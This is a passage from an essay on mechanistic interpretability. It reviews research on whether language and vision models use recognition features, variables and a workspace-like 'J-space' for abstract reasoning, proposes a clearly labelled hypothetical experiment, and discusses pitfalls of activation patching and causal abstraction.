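Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results through global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. It holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly in isolation. A shared workspace takes in a small amount of information at a time and broadcasts it to the other processes, so that people can report it and reason with it. Practised skills can run without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar functional role, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

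The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory's best-known neural version. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the discovery a landmark but list several differences from the brain.

One concerns ignition, the sudden, all-or-none way in which information enters the human workspace. The Anthropic team responded with an experiment on ambiguous words. They replaced a country's embedding in a sentence with a mixture of two countries,

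(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

where e_A and e_B are the two embeddings, and gradually raised α from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from country B to country A. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. However, a similar switch appeared when the researchers measured the whole activation without using the J-lens. It may be a general property of the middle layers, which turn graded evidence into a definite interpretation, and not a special way of entering the J-space.

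The J-space also differs from human working memory in capacity. It typically holds about 25 active directions, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that many of the 25 are different aspects of one idea, and tests with word lists support this. When the model read unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any point across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared in the J-space after the model had read only a few. The J-space seemed to hold the category, which the J-lens could show only as its members.

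The brain also keeps information in its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers, and text the model writes and rereads, could do part of what these loops do.

In the external commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, mostly from the research organisation Eleos AI, separate three claims of increasing strength:

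- Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form a unified stream, with common mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
- The stream is a global workspace, which connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them.

They find the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. The J-lens selects directions that influence later words, so it could group together representations that have wide effects through unrelated mechanisms. One set might be used for arithmetic and another for creative writing, with little contact between them. The third claim also requires modules, and the Anthropic researchers say they have no evidence of clearly separate ones.

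The first claim is enough to make the J-space important for reasoning with features. The second claim matters more for premise 3, because if arithmetic and story-writing use separate sets of representations, a model might reason flexibly within each set but be unable to combine their contents freely.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears in it as two separate words, and an idea that no word expresses may not appear at all. Some tasks that seem not to need the J-space might therefore use concepts that the lens can't read.

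Gurnee and colleagues show that a question can bring a line's length into the J-space, but they also can't explain how information enters it. That explanation is the most important part of the idea of copying, and it is still missing.

The researchers also can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that a model uses it to pass an intermediate result to whichever operation the context specifies, but they don't know how generally this holds. They also propose that independence from the J-space could serve as a definition of "automatic" for language models. That would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. The claim is informative only if researchers classify a task before they run the ablation, and the odd-one-out and analogy results show how difficult that is.

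### An attempt to replicate the findings

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, received an advance draft and tried to reproduce the work with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They built the J-lens from 25 short texts, compared with 1,000 in the original. As Nanda reports in the external commentary, some of the results carried over:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
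|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model what to think about | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Swapping the intermediate step in multi-hop questions | Unclear |
| Planning rhymes | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

In the multi-hop test, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and involved pairs with closely related directions, such as France and Paris. That would be the same problem as a "spider" direction that contains a little "eight". The weaker model or mistakes in the replication could explain the failures on rhymes and arithmetic.

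Nanda is convinced that language models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it, but offers no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace. Nanda doesn't list the language swap, the line-length study or the fourteen-task ablation, which are the experiments that bear most directly on whether automatic and flexible tasks use the same representation.

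## Variables, roles and relations

A network could have a perfect feature for every word in its vocabulary and still fail to detect what "lamp river lamp" and "stone cup stone" have in common. Both follow the pattern ABA, in which the third word is the same as the first, whatever the words are. In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and his colleagues used patterns like this to test whether seven-month-old infants can learn rules.

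Learning the ABA pattern works better than storing examples of it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000 × 9,999, or about 100 million, ABA sequences, and a network that can represent "the same as the first word" can handle all of them.

To do this, a network has to represent roles and variables as well as features for particular contents. Roles are the places in a pattern or relation that different things can fill, and variables are signals that stand for whatever fills a role. The swaps of France for China replaced one content with another, so they provide little evidence about whether a model has variables.

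### Who loves whom

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument against neural networks as models of thought was largely about roles. They started from systematicity, which Fodor later used against recognitional concepts. It is the claim that someone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". The two thoughts involve the same three concepts and differ only in who fills which role. If a network represents a thought by activating features for John, Mary and loving, its activations will be the same for both. It could instead have a separate unit for each whole thought, but then it might be able to represent one and not the other.

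A symbol system avoids the problem by building both thoughts from the same parts according to the same rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could explain systematicity only by implementing a symbol system, and that the explanation would then lie in the symbols.

Defenders of neural networks, or connectionists, replied that vectors can have parts too. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed giving each role its own vector, multiplying it by the vector for whatever fills the role, and adding up the results:

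T = John × loverᵀ + Mary × belovedᵀ

Suppose John is (1, 0), Mary is (0, 1), the lover role is (1, 0) and the beloved role is (0, 1). Simply adding John and Mary gives (1, 1) whoever loves whom. The products keep the two thoughts apart:

| Thought | T | T × lover |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0), John |
| Mary loves John | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 1), Mary |

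Smolensky's scheme uses the same vector for John in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and a single multiplication is enough to recover the lover from either representation. This proves that a network can represent roles, but Smolensky designed the scheme by hand. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

### From words to variables and back

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a rule, either ABA or ABB, and the first two words of a third. The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on associations between them. The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

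Consider this prompt, whose correct continuation is "door":

lamp river lamp / stone cup stone / door fish …

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves it in three stages, each performed by a different set of attention heads.

| Heads | Layers | What they do in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | Early | At the second "lamp", they find the matching word and record that this position has role A. They do the same at the second "stone". |
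| Symbolic induction heads | Middle | At the end of the prompt, they look back at the third word of each example and predict that role A comes next. |
| Retrieval heads | Late | They find the word with role A in the unfinished example and fetch "door". |

The first stage works because an attention head can compare one kind of information and pass on another. Its queries and keys identify the words, so the second "lamp" matches the first. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that the values it collects contain only the matching word's position within the example. The output would encode "same as the first item" but not "lamp". The variable A is therefore a kind of pointer to the first position, which the retrieval heads use to find a word.

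#### Changing the role but not the word

To test this, the researchers needed prompts in which the same word had different roles. In our example, they could pair the first prompt with this one:

river lamp lamp / cup stone stone / fish door …

This prompt follows ABB, and its correct continuation is also "door". The complete examples in both prompts end with "lamp" and "stone", but those words have role A in the first prompt and role B in the second.

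Suppose a researcher copies the activations at those words from the second prompt into the first. The answer should not change if the activations encode only the word's identity. But if they encode its role, the model should apply ABB to "door fish" and answer "fish", which is the wrong answer to both original prompts. A hidden copy of the answer could not produce this result, so the design avoids the concern that a "spider" direction might partly encode "eight".

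As the hypothesis predicts, patching made the expected answer more likely in early layers at the third word of each example and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule fixed and swapped the two words in the unfinished example. In this test, the effect appeared in late layers.

The heads also attended to the expected words. For example, the symbol abstraction heads attended from the third word to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. To get the same result with low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them.

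#### How abstract the variables are

The variables are not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts and found that outputs for the same role were similar even when the words differed. But outputs for the same word were also slightly similar, so some information about the word remained. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

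The patching results come from 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly, and the score measures how far the model's preference shifted, not how often its answer changed. The ablation result is also less specific than it looks, because heads with high scores might matter for many tasks and removing them could damage the model generally. Testing the ablated model on an unrelated task would help settle this.

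There is some evidence that the middle stage serves other tasks. The heads that scored highly as symbolic induction heads were largely the ones that produce "function vectors", which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate (correlation 0.82). The correlation with ordinary induction heads, which continue a literal repeated sequence, was only 0.13.

The study tested only two rules, so it can't establish how far the mechanism extends. A pointer to an earlier position is enough for ABA and ABB, but "John loves Mary" needs roles that don't depend on word order, since "Mary is loved by John" means the same thing. The computation is still not content-specific in Shea's terms, because it works for words with no learned connection to each other. That makes it better evidence for premise 3 than the country swaps, where the model had already learned every answer.

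### What makes a network learn variables

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a similar task to find out when variables develop. Each prompt had one complete example and two words of a second. The main network was a transformer with the same design as the smallest GPT-2.

Their main test changed the role of the third word while leaving the word itself alone. For an ABA prompt, they computed

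h′ = h − (average activation in ABA prompts) + (average activation in ABB prompts)

at that word in every layer. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the other rule's answer. Because the averages came from prompts with many different words, a high flip rate means that the network has a signal for the role that works whatever the words are.

More varied training data produced much higher flip rates:

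| What the researchers varied | Least varied | More varied |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% with 50 words | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |

In another experiment, some words appeared only in role A during training and others only in role B. When this applied to every word, the flip rate fell from 98% to near 0%, although accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed close to perfect. The network could succeed by learning which words go with which role. Networks with a small vocabulary then failed when the researchers reversed the roles, but those with a large vocabulary still succeeded.

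With a vocabulary of 50, the transformer's flip rate was 0% when its accuracy converged, but rose sharply after several times as many training steps. So ordinary training can replace a successful shortcut with a more general solution, whereas Clark and Karmiloff-Smith claim that network training stops reorganising knowledge once a task is going well. A much smaller transformer's flip rate was already 96% when its accuracy converged. Li and Webb think this transformer was too small to learn the shortcut.

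Attention wasn't necessary. A network made only of MLP layers also reached a flip rate of 100%, although it took about twice as long to learn the task. Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, they rotated the activations at the end of the prompt so that the output layer could read the right word. For the MLP network, a high flip rate shows that a consistent direction represents the rule, but Li and Webb acknowledge that they don't know how the network applies it. Diverse data seems to favour variables in general, but networks can differ in how they use them.

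### Do relations replace recognition features?

A symbol abstraction head has to recognise that two words match before it can discard their identity, and a retrieval head has to recover the word at the end. Recognition features are therefore the input to the process and determine its output, and only the stage between these two heads can work largely without them.

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) tested this dependence more directly in an earlier study, *Beyond the Doors of Perception*. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, to judge whether two objects had the same colour and shape. In a harder task, the networks judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation. Two red circles match two blue squares on this task, because the objects within each pair are the same. Networks already trained on large image collections, including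 CLIP's vision network, scored at least 97% on both tasks after this further training.

In CLIP's network, attention in the early layers mostly stayed within each object, and these layers represented colour and shape separately. From about the middle layers, attention moved between objects. When the researchers changed one object's colour signal in the early layers to match the other's, the network changed its answer from "different" to "same". The comparison must therefore use the recognition features.

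The researchers then gave both objects the same colour vector, one that didn't correspond to any real colour. A comparison that worked for any vector would still give the answer "same". The network did well with sums of two real colour vectors, less well with blends of two, and failed with random vectors. Its comparison worked only on vectors that resembled its usual input, although it had not memorised pairs of colours. Random vectors could also have disrupted the network in other ways, so this result only roughly indicates how abstract the comparison is.

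After comparing the two objects, CLIP's network represented the relation itself. On the harder task, adding a "different" direction to a "same" pair at layer 5 made the network treat that pair as different, whatever the objects looked like. In deeper layers the edit no longer worked, although a probe could still read the relation almost perfectly. A signal can therefore remain readable after the network has stopped using it, as with the visual information that Xu and colleagues tested.

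Transformers that began with random weights scored 50.1% on the harder task, which is chance. Training that encouraged separate features for colour and shape raised this to 54.4%, while training that encouraged attention within objects first and between them later left it at 50.1%. With both kinds of training, accuracy reached 94.1%, though it was 77.4% on new combinations of colour and shape. In these networks, relational judgments required both good recognition features and later computations.

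#### When objects and patterns compete

Recognition features can also lead a model to match objects instead of relations. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models two pictures that shared a nonsense name and the pattern small–large–small. They then asked which of two new pictures had the same name. One had the same pattern but new objects, and the other had the original objects but broke the pattern. Neither choice is strictly wrong, but young children tend to match objects, while adults prefer the pattern.

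When answering immediately, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 chose the pattern every time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 43% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 32%. In open models, early layers grouped pictures by their objects, and late layers grouped them by pattern. Minegishi and colleagues describe these as two competing circuits.

The late circuit may still depend on the early features even though they compete for the answer, since detecting small–large–small requires some representation of size. In a further test, the researchers slightly varied the colours and sizes of individual objects, while keeping "red" recognisably red and "small" small. One small Gemma model then chose the pattern about 50% of the time, down from about 75%. Less precise recognition may have made the relation harder to compute, but the researchers leave the cause open.

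### Which colour belongs to which shape

A picture of a red square and a blue circle activates the same colour and shape features as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. To tell them apart, a vision-language model has to solve the binding problem by working out which colour belongs to which shape. A language model solves the same problem when it keeps track of who prepares a meal and who eats it.

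In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model, links colours and shapes to objects using "position IDs", signals that encode where an object is regardless of what it is. One set of attention heads computes the position of the object being asked about, and later heads use that position to retrieve its colour and shape. When the researchers swapped the position signals of two objects, the model gave the wrong object's colour. The swap was 93–99% effective in the layers that contain the later heads.

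The position signals were weaker when objects shared colours or shapes. In a grid of 16 objects, accuracy was 79% when the objects were distinctive and 59% when they were not. Replacing the weaker signals with average position signals from the distinctive pictures raised accuracy from 59% to 70%, so weak position signals caused a substantial part of the difficulty.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) explains why shared features cause interference. If a model looks for a green T using separate features for "green" and "T", a green L and a red T each match in part and attract its attention. The separate-units layout would prevent this, so some interference may be a consequence of using features that recombine freely. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, similarly found that older models counted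 overlapping shapes better when each had its own colour, though they attribute this to models' difficulty in examining a picture one part at a time.

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that in five models most of the information about objects' positions comes from the vision encoder. The language model, which does the reasoning, plays a smaller part. Information about an object's position also appears in the encoder's vectors for the background around it. Strengthening this information corrected up to 55% of the models' mistakes about natural photographs. A network trained for recognition can therefore supply an object's features and also the index they are attached to, which a later computation uses as a variable.

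How a network binds also varies with training. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text tracked objects in a text mainly by their position, while models also trained on images did so mainly by matching their content. The paper calls the second method "symbolic", but Yang and colleagues use that word for variables that leave content out. The term "symbolic mechanism" therefore doesn't specify how a network binds.

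### Reasoning without learned features

Researchers have often measured abstract reasoning with visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Santoro, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, trained networks on such puzzles but withheld certain combinations during training. For example, a network might first see a steady progression only in the colour of lines, then have to recognise one in the size of shapes. The best network scored just above 75% on the kinds of puzzles it had trained on. The networks also did well when familiar relations appeared in new combinations, but much worse on values outside the training range, such as light colours after training on dark ones.

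A network trained on many puzzles may succeed by memorizing similar ones. In *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, Barak and Loewenstein (2024) ruled this out by starting each puzzle with a new network with random weights. Each puzzle showed five pictures in which one property, such as the number of shapes, increased steadily while other properties stayed constant or varied at random. The network then had to choose the sixth picture from four options.

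The network turned each picture x into a single number Z(x). Before it answered, it adjusted its weights in ten small steps to reduce the average of

[Z(xᵢ) − Z(xᵢ₊₁) + θ]²

over the four pairs of neighbouring pictures, where θ is an adjustable constant. This quantity is small when Z changes by the same amount at every step. The network then chose the option that best continued the series. Averaged over all conditions, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

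The network's accuracy depended mostly on training the later layers. The first layers were convolutional, like those Buckner discusses. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 57%, when the researchers left these first layers at their random values, but it fell to 34% when they froze the later layers instead. Some of the random filters happened to respond more strongly as the shapes increased in size or number, and the later layers learned to amplify those responses.

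This shows that some tasks researchers call abstract reasoning do not require features learned for recognition. The network still needed signals that varied with the relevant property, but it could get them without learning to recognise anything.

However, the reasoning involved is very limited. The formula already assumes that some property changes steadily, so the network only has to identify which one. When the property alternated between two values, as in ABAB, accuracy was 24%, no better than guessing. Random features also can't help much with questions about pesetas, which require knowledge of the world. Training on 1,000 easy puzzles raised accuracy from 58% to 74% on puzzles about the same property but lowered it on puzzles about other properties.

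*GPT-5.6 Series* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports high scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Networks therefore do not fail such puzzles outright, but the scores do not show how they solve them. Minegishi and colleagues provide a little evidence from the older ARC-AGI-1. Removing the heads that favoured patterns in their picture task reduced performance on these puzzles more than removing random heads did, so some of the same components seem to contribute to both tasks. But when models wrote out their reasoning on the picture task, they could choose the pattern without relying on those heads. A model may therefore use a different mechanism when it solves a puzzle in writing than when it answers immediately.

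## Experiments that separate recognition use from reasoning use

Researchers can test whether a model uses the same feature for recognition and for reasoning by making the same change to its activations during one task of each kind. The two tasks should otherwise be as alike as possible.

### Four tasks on the same passage

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model reasons with its features for British English. They write 200 short passages that contain British spellings, such as "grey" and "neighbour", but mention no country. They also write an American version of each passage that differs only in its spelling. The model reads the same passage in four tasks:

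| Task | What follows the passage | British answer | American answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | More of the text, up to a word with two spellings | favourite | favorite |
| Report | A question about the variety of English | British | American |
| Inference from a known fact | A question about which side of the road people drive on in the writer's country | left | right |
| Inference from a new rule | A made-up rule that British writers get a red ticket and American writers a blue one, and a question about this writer's ticket | red | blue |

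Every task has two possible answers, and the model has to answer immediately, so the answer format is less likely to explain a difference between tasks than it was in the fourteen-task ablation. In half of the ticket trials, the researchers reverse the rule, so British writers get the blue ticket.

The researchers look for candidate features in a separate set of passages. The "continuation direction" is the average difference between the model's activations on the British and American versions of each passage while it continues the text. The "question direction" is the average difference while it answers several questions about the writer's country, such as its currency and its emergency phone number. Averaging over several questions makes the direction less likely to encode the answer to one of them. Neither search uses the driving question or the ticket rule, so these two tasks test combinations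 that played no part in finding the feature.

To swap British for American along a direction d of length 1, the researchers compute

h′ = h + (m − d · h)d

where d · h is the amount of that direction in the activation h, and m is its average amount in the American versions. This changes only the chosen direction. They make the swap at every token and in the same layers for all four tasks. The swap of Spanish for French covered only the question's tokens.

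### An invented set of results

This table gives invented results for the experiment. Each number is the percentage of trials in which the model gave the American answer to a British passage.

| Change to the activations | Spelling | Name of the variety | Driving side | Ticket colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Random direction, change of the same size | 3% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
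| Continuation direction | 78% | 9% | 8% | 11% |
| Question direction | 6% | 86% | 74% | 61% |

Subtracting the rate for random directions gives the effect of each swap. The continuation direction has an effect of 75 percentage points on spelling and 2 on the driving question. The question direction has an effect of 3 points on spelling and 68 on the driving question. Results like these would suggest that the model represents British English in two formats, one for writing and one for answering questions.

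The ticket result would be the best evidence of reasoning, because the model can't have learned a made-up rule in training. But the 61% average could also come from a direction that mostly promotes the word "blue". For example, the swap might produce the American answer in 98% of trials when that answer was "blue" and in 24% when it was "red". The researchers can exclude this only if the rates are similar for both versions of the rule.

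### The four possible outcomes

A swap along one direction can change the network's output on the recognition task, the reasoning task, both or neither. Each outcome has a simple explanation and at least one alternative.

| Tasks that change | Simplest explanation | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both tasks read the same signal | The swap came before the model copied the signal into a second format |
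| Recognition only | Only the continuation reads the signal | The inference had already read it in an earlier layer |
| Reasoning only | Only the inference reads the signal | The continuation has other evidence, since each British spelling makes another more likely |
| Neither | The model uses the signal for neither task | The swap was too weak, later layers undid it, or there were too few trials |

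Repeating the swap at different layers helps separate these explanations. If an early swap changes both tasks and a later one changes only the inference, the model probably makes a copy between those layers. The experiment that swapped Spanish for French gave the "reasoning only" result.

A result of "neither" is the hardest to interpret. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, examined a benchmark for recognising what drones intend to do. They tried to decode from a network's activations how fast each drone was moving towards or away from the observer, and the best correlation was 0.08. With their sample, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so this result was weak evidence about whether the activations contained the information. They checked this limit by adding artificial signals of known strength to the data and testing whether their method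 found them.

A similar calculation works for the invented experiment. If the model gives the American answer at a rate p without a real effect, the smallest increase that n trials per condition would usually detect is roughly

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 6%, this is about 7 percentage points for 200 trials and 21 for 20 trials. The report task is a further check, because a swap that changes the name of the variety but not the driving side was at least strong enough to affect one answer.

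### Why a difference in one direction is weak evidence

Swapping the question direction changes the driving answer but not the spelling. If the researchers had found only this direction, they couldn't have concluded that the model writes and reasons with different signals, because both tasks might depend on the same signal, with the driving question needing more of it. For example, if an ablation cuts the signal's strength from 1 to 0.4, the model will fail a task that needs 0.6 and pass one that needs 0.3.

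This explanation doesn't work if a second intervention has the opposite effect. Let A(s) and B(s) be the model's accuracy on two tasks when a shared signal has strength s, and suppose that neither accuracy falls as s rises. One intervention leaves the signal at strength s₁ and harms only task A. Another leaves it at s₂ and harms only task B. Then

A(s₁) < A(s₂), so s₁ < s₂

B(s₂) < B(s₁), so s₂ < s₁

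The two lines can't both be true, so the tasks can't depend on a single shared signal in this way. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients with different brain injuries.

The proof assumes that a stronger signal never makes a task harder. Shu's experiments, in which the same signal helped one output and hindered another, show that this isn't always true. Researchers should therefore also match the tasks for difficulty. They can choose trials on which the model's initial preference,

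log P(British answer) − log P(American answer),

is about the same in every task, then measure how far it moves as they strengthen the swap. If the spelling also changes once the swap is twice as strong, the two tasks differ only in degree.

### Patches that create the effect they measure

An intervention can change an answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

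h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the signal. If the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output. Patching along this direction turns variation in the first unit into activity in the second, whose route to the output Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

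They found the same problem in GPT-2 Small. The model read that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and the correct next word was "Mary". They trained one direction in an MLP layer and one in the residual stream so that patching along either one would change the answer as if the names had appeared in the other order. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

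| What the researchers patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its causally disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole layer or stream at that position | −8% | 123.6% |

Both controls removed most or all of the effect in the MLP layer but little of it in the residual stream. Disconnected directions are common in this MLP layer because it converts 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its input space can't affect its output.

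Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a real representation can lie partly along directions that the next weights ignore, so finding such a part doesn't discredit the representation. They also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this measure is too strict, because several components may jointly produce the answer, and three with an effect of this size would change it.

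Wu and colleagues also apply the first control to the third unit of the tiny network, which carries the signal. Without the disconnected part, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct unit seems to fail the control. But they don't rescale the remaining direction to length 1. With rescaling, the same calculation gives 5. It also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because only one direction can affect the output of a network with a single output. The tiny network is therefore a poor test of this control. For GPT-2, patching the whole layer is more convincing, unless the layer contains two signals that normally cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues think is unlikely.

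#### Joining two unrelated signals

A patch can also connect two signals that the model uses for different purposes. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched Pythia-1B, a small language model, for a feature that makes verbs plural after female subjects, as in "the woman are". English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. The search still found a direction that seemed to control this behavior, by linking a signal for gender to one for plural verbs.

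This fault is especially serious for claims about reasoning, because it can make a recognition feature look like the input to an operation that never uses it. If the researchers in the British English experiment had trained a direction to change "left" to "right", they might have obtained a mixture of a signal for British spelling and a signal that promotes the word "right". Finding the direction without using the test answers avoids this problem, and reversing the ticket rule would help to expose it.

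The second case is more troubling because the feature was plausible. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1, and the search found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to represent this carry. Changing the feature could lower an answer by 10, for example from 91 to 81. Yet when the researchers ablated the two dimensions involved, the model still got 98.8% of two-digit sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and about the same after ablating random dimensions.

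They also moved activations to many points in those two dimensions and recorded the output at each. If a feature is genuine, activations from ordinary inputs should already lie in the region that produces their own answer, as they did for normal subject-verb agreement. For the two false features, the inputs differed along one direction, but the outputs changed along a perpendicular one.

### Compensation and rebuilt information

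Dormant pathways make an unused feature look important, but compensation can cause the opposite error. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that later components can partly make up for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varies with the input. To control for this, researchers can record which later components respond to the ablation, hold them at their original values and repeat the test. Holding them can also block effects that normally pass through them, so it's best to hold only the components whose response counteracts the ablation.

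A later layer can also rebuild the information itself. If researchers remove the signal for British English in layer 10, layer 15 may compute it again from the spelling of earlier words. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in mice. During a delay before a movement, activity in both hemispheres predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its predictive activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the delay ended. If they had silenced only one, its activity would have seemed unnecessary because the other hemisphere could restore it.

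The equivalent test in a network is to probe later layers after an ablation. If the information has returned, researchers can remove it from those layers too. Gurnee and colleagues used a related control by holding a concept's J-space coordinates fixed.

### Activations outside their normal range

A sudden intervention can also exaggerate a component's importance. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Silencing it disrupts singing immediately, partly because the silencing disturbs other circuits, but birds with permanent damage there recover their song.

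An ablation or a strong steering vector can give later layers activations unlike any they received in training. Such a change is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but misleading if it switches on pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Researchers can use random changes and unrelated tasks as controls, compare the altered activations with normal ones, and take replacement values from real inputs.

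These controls have limits. *Parasite Features* notes that a patched activation may fall within the model's normal range but still be abnormal for that input. Even the swap in the invented experiment combines British spellings with an American signal, which few ordinary passages would do. Any test that changes one signal to see what would happen has this problem to some degree.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

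Researchers sometimes make the more ambitious claim that a network implements a particular algorithm, such as "identify the country, then look up which side of the road people drive on". A framework called causal abstraction makes this claim precise by requiring that each change to a step of the algorithm have a matching change in the network with the same effect on the answer.

To find the matching change, researchers often train a map φ that rewrites the activations h in new coordinates. They compute φ(h), replace the coordinates for one step of the algorithm with those from another input, and convert the result back to activations with φ⁻¹. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of replacements that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

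In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can take any form, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under conditions they consider reasonable. One condition is that every layer keeps different inputs distinct. φ can then act, in effect, as a lookup table that matches each input to a change that produces the required answer, so a perfect fit may reflect the flexibility of φ more than how the network works.

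The problem also appeared in practice when the researchers used a flexible map to reach 100% accuracy on the Mary and John task with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. The fit failed when the test used different names from those in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only on a fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues take this as a reason to favour linear maps, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. *Parasite Features* later showed that linear maps can find false features too.

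Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the framework without disputing the theorem. They accept that every such network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives a researcher control over the output. But they argue that not every implementation is a good explanation, because a good one should predict what the system will do with new inputs. If a child uses a general algorithm to judge whether two pairs of faces and shapes show the same relation, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces.

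They also list three conditions for saying that something represents a property. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the representation must be capable of being wrong. The last condition suggests a test for the British English experiment. Some American passages will contain British spellings, perhaps in a quotation. If the question direction takes its British value on one of these, the model should output that people in the writer's country drive on the left. The direction would then predict the model's mistakes without any intervention.

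The two sides disagree mainly about how much the word "implements" should imply. For abstract reasoning, the relevant standard is the stricter one that Geiger and colleagues set for explanations, because premise 3 requires a feature to work in new combinations. A map that fails when the names change provides no evidence that a feature can do this. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match doesn't show where in the network each variable is.

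### Which conclusions the evidence permits

Hu and colleagues propose principles for moving from such results to claims about mechanisms. The most basic is that every conclusion depends on the measure used. The effect of the MLP patch in GPT-2 looked substantial when measured by preferences but negligible when measured by the number of changed answers, so a study should report both measures.

Reading British English from the activations shows only that the information is available. If a swap changes the driving answer, the signal is causally relevant, but several accounts of its role could still be true. To establish its role, researchers have to state in advance which answers should change and which should not. If the model uses the question direction to represent the writer's country, the swap should change the ticket colour as the rule requires and leave answers about the passage's plot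 unchanged.

Knowing what two signals do doesn't show how they are connected. If the model copies the continuation direction into the question direction, an early change to the continuation direction should alter the question direction and, through it, the driving answer. Holding the question direction fixed should then keep the answer from changing. If the answer still changes, the information must have reached it by another route.

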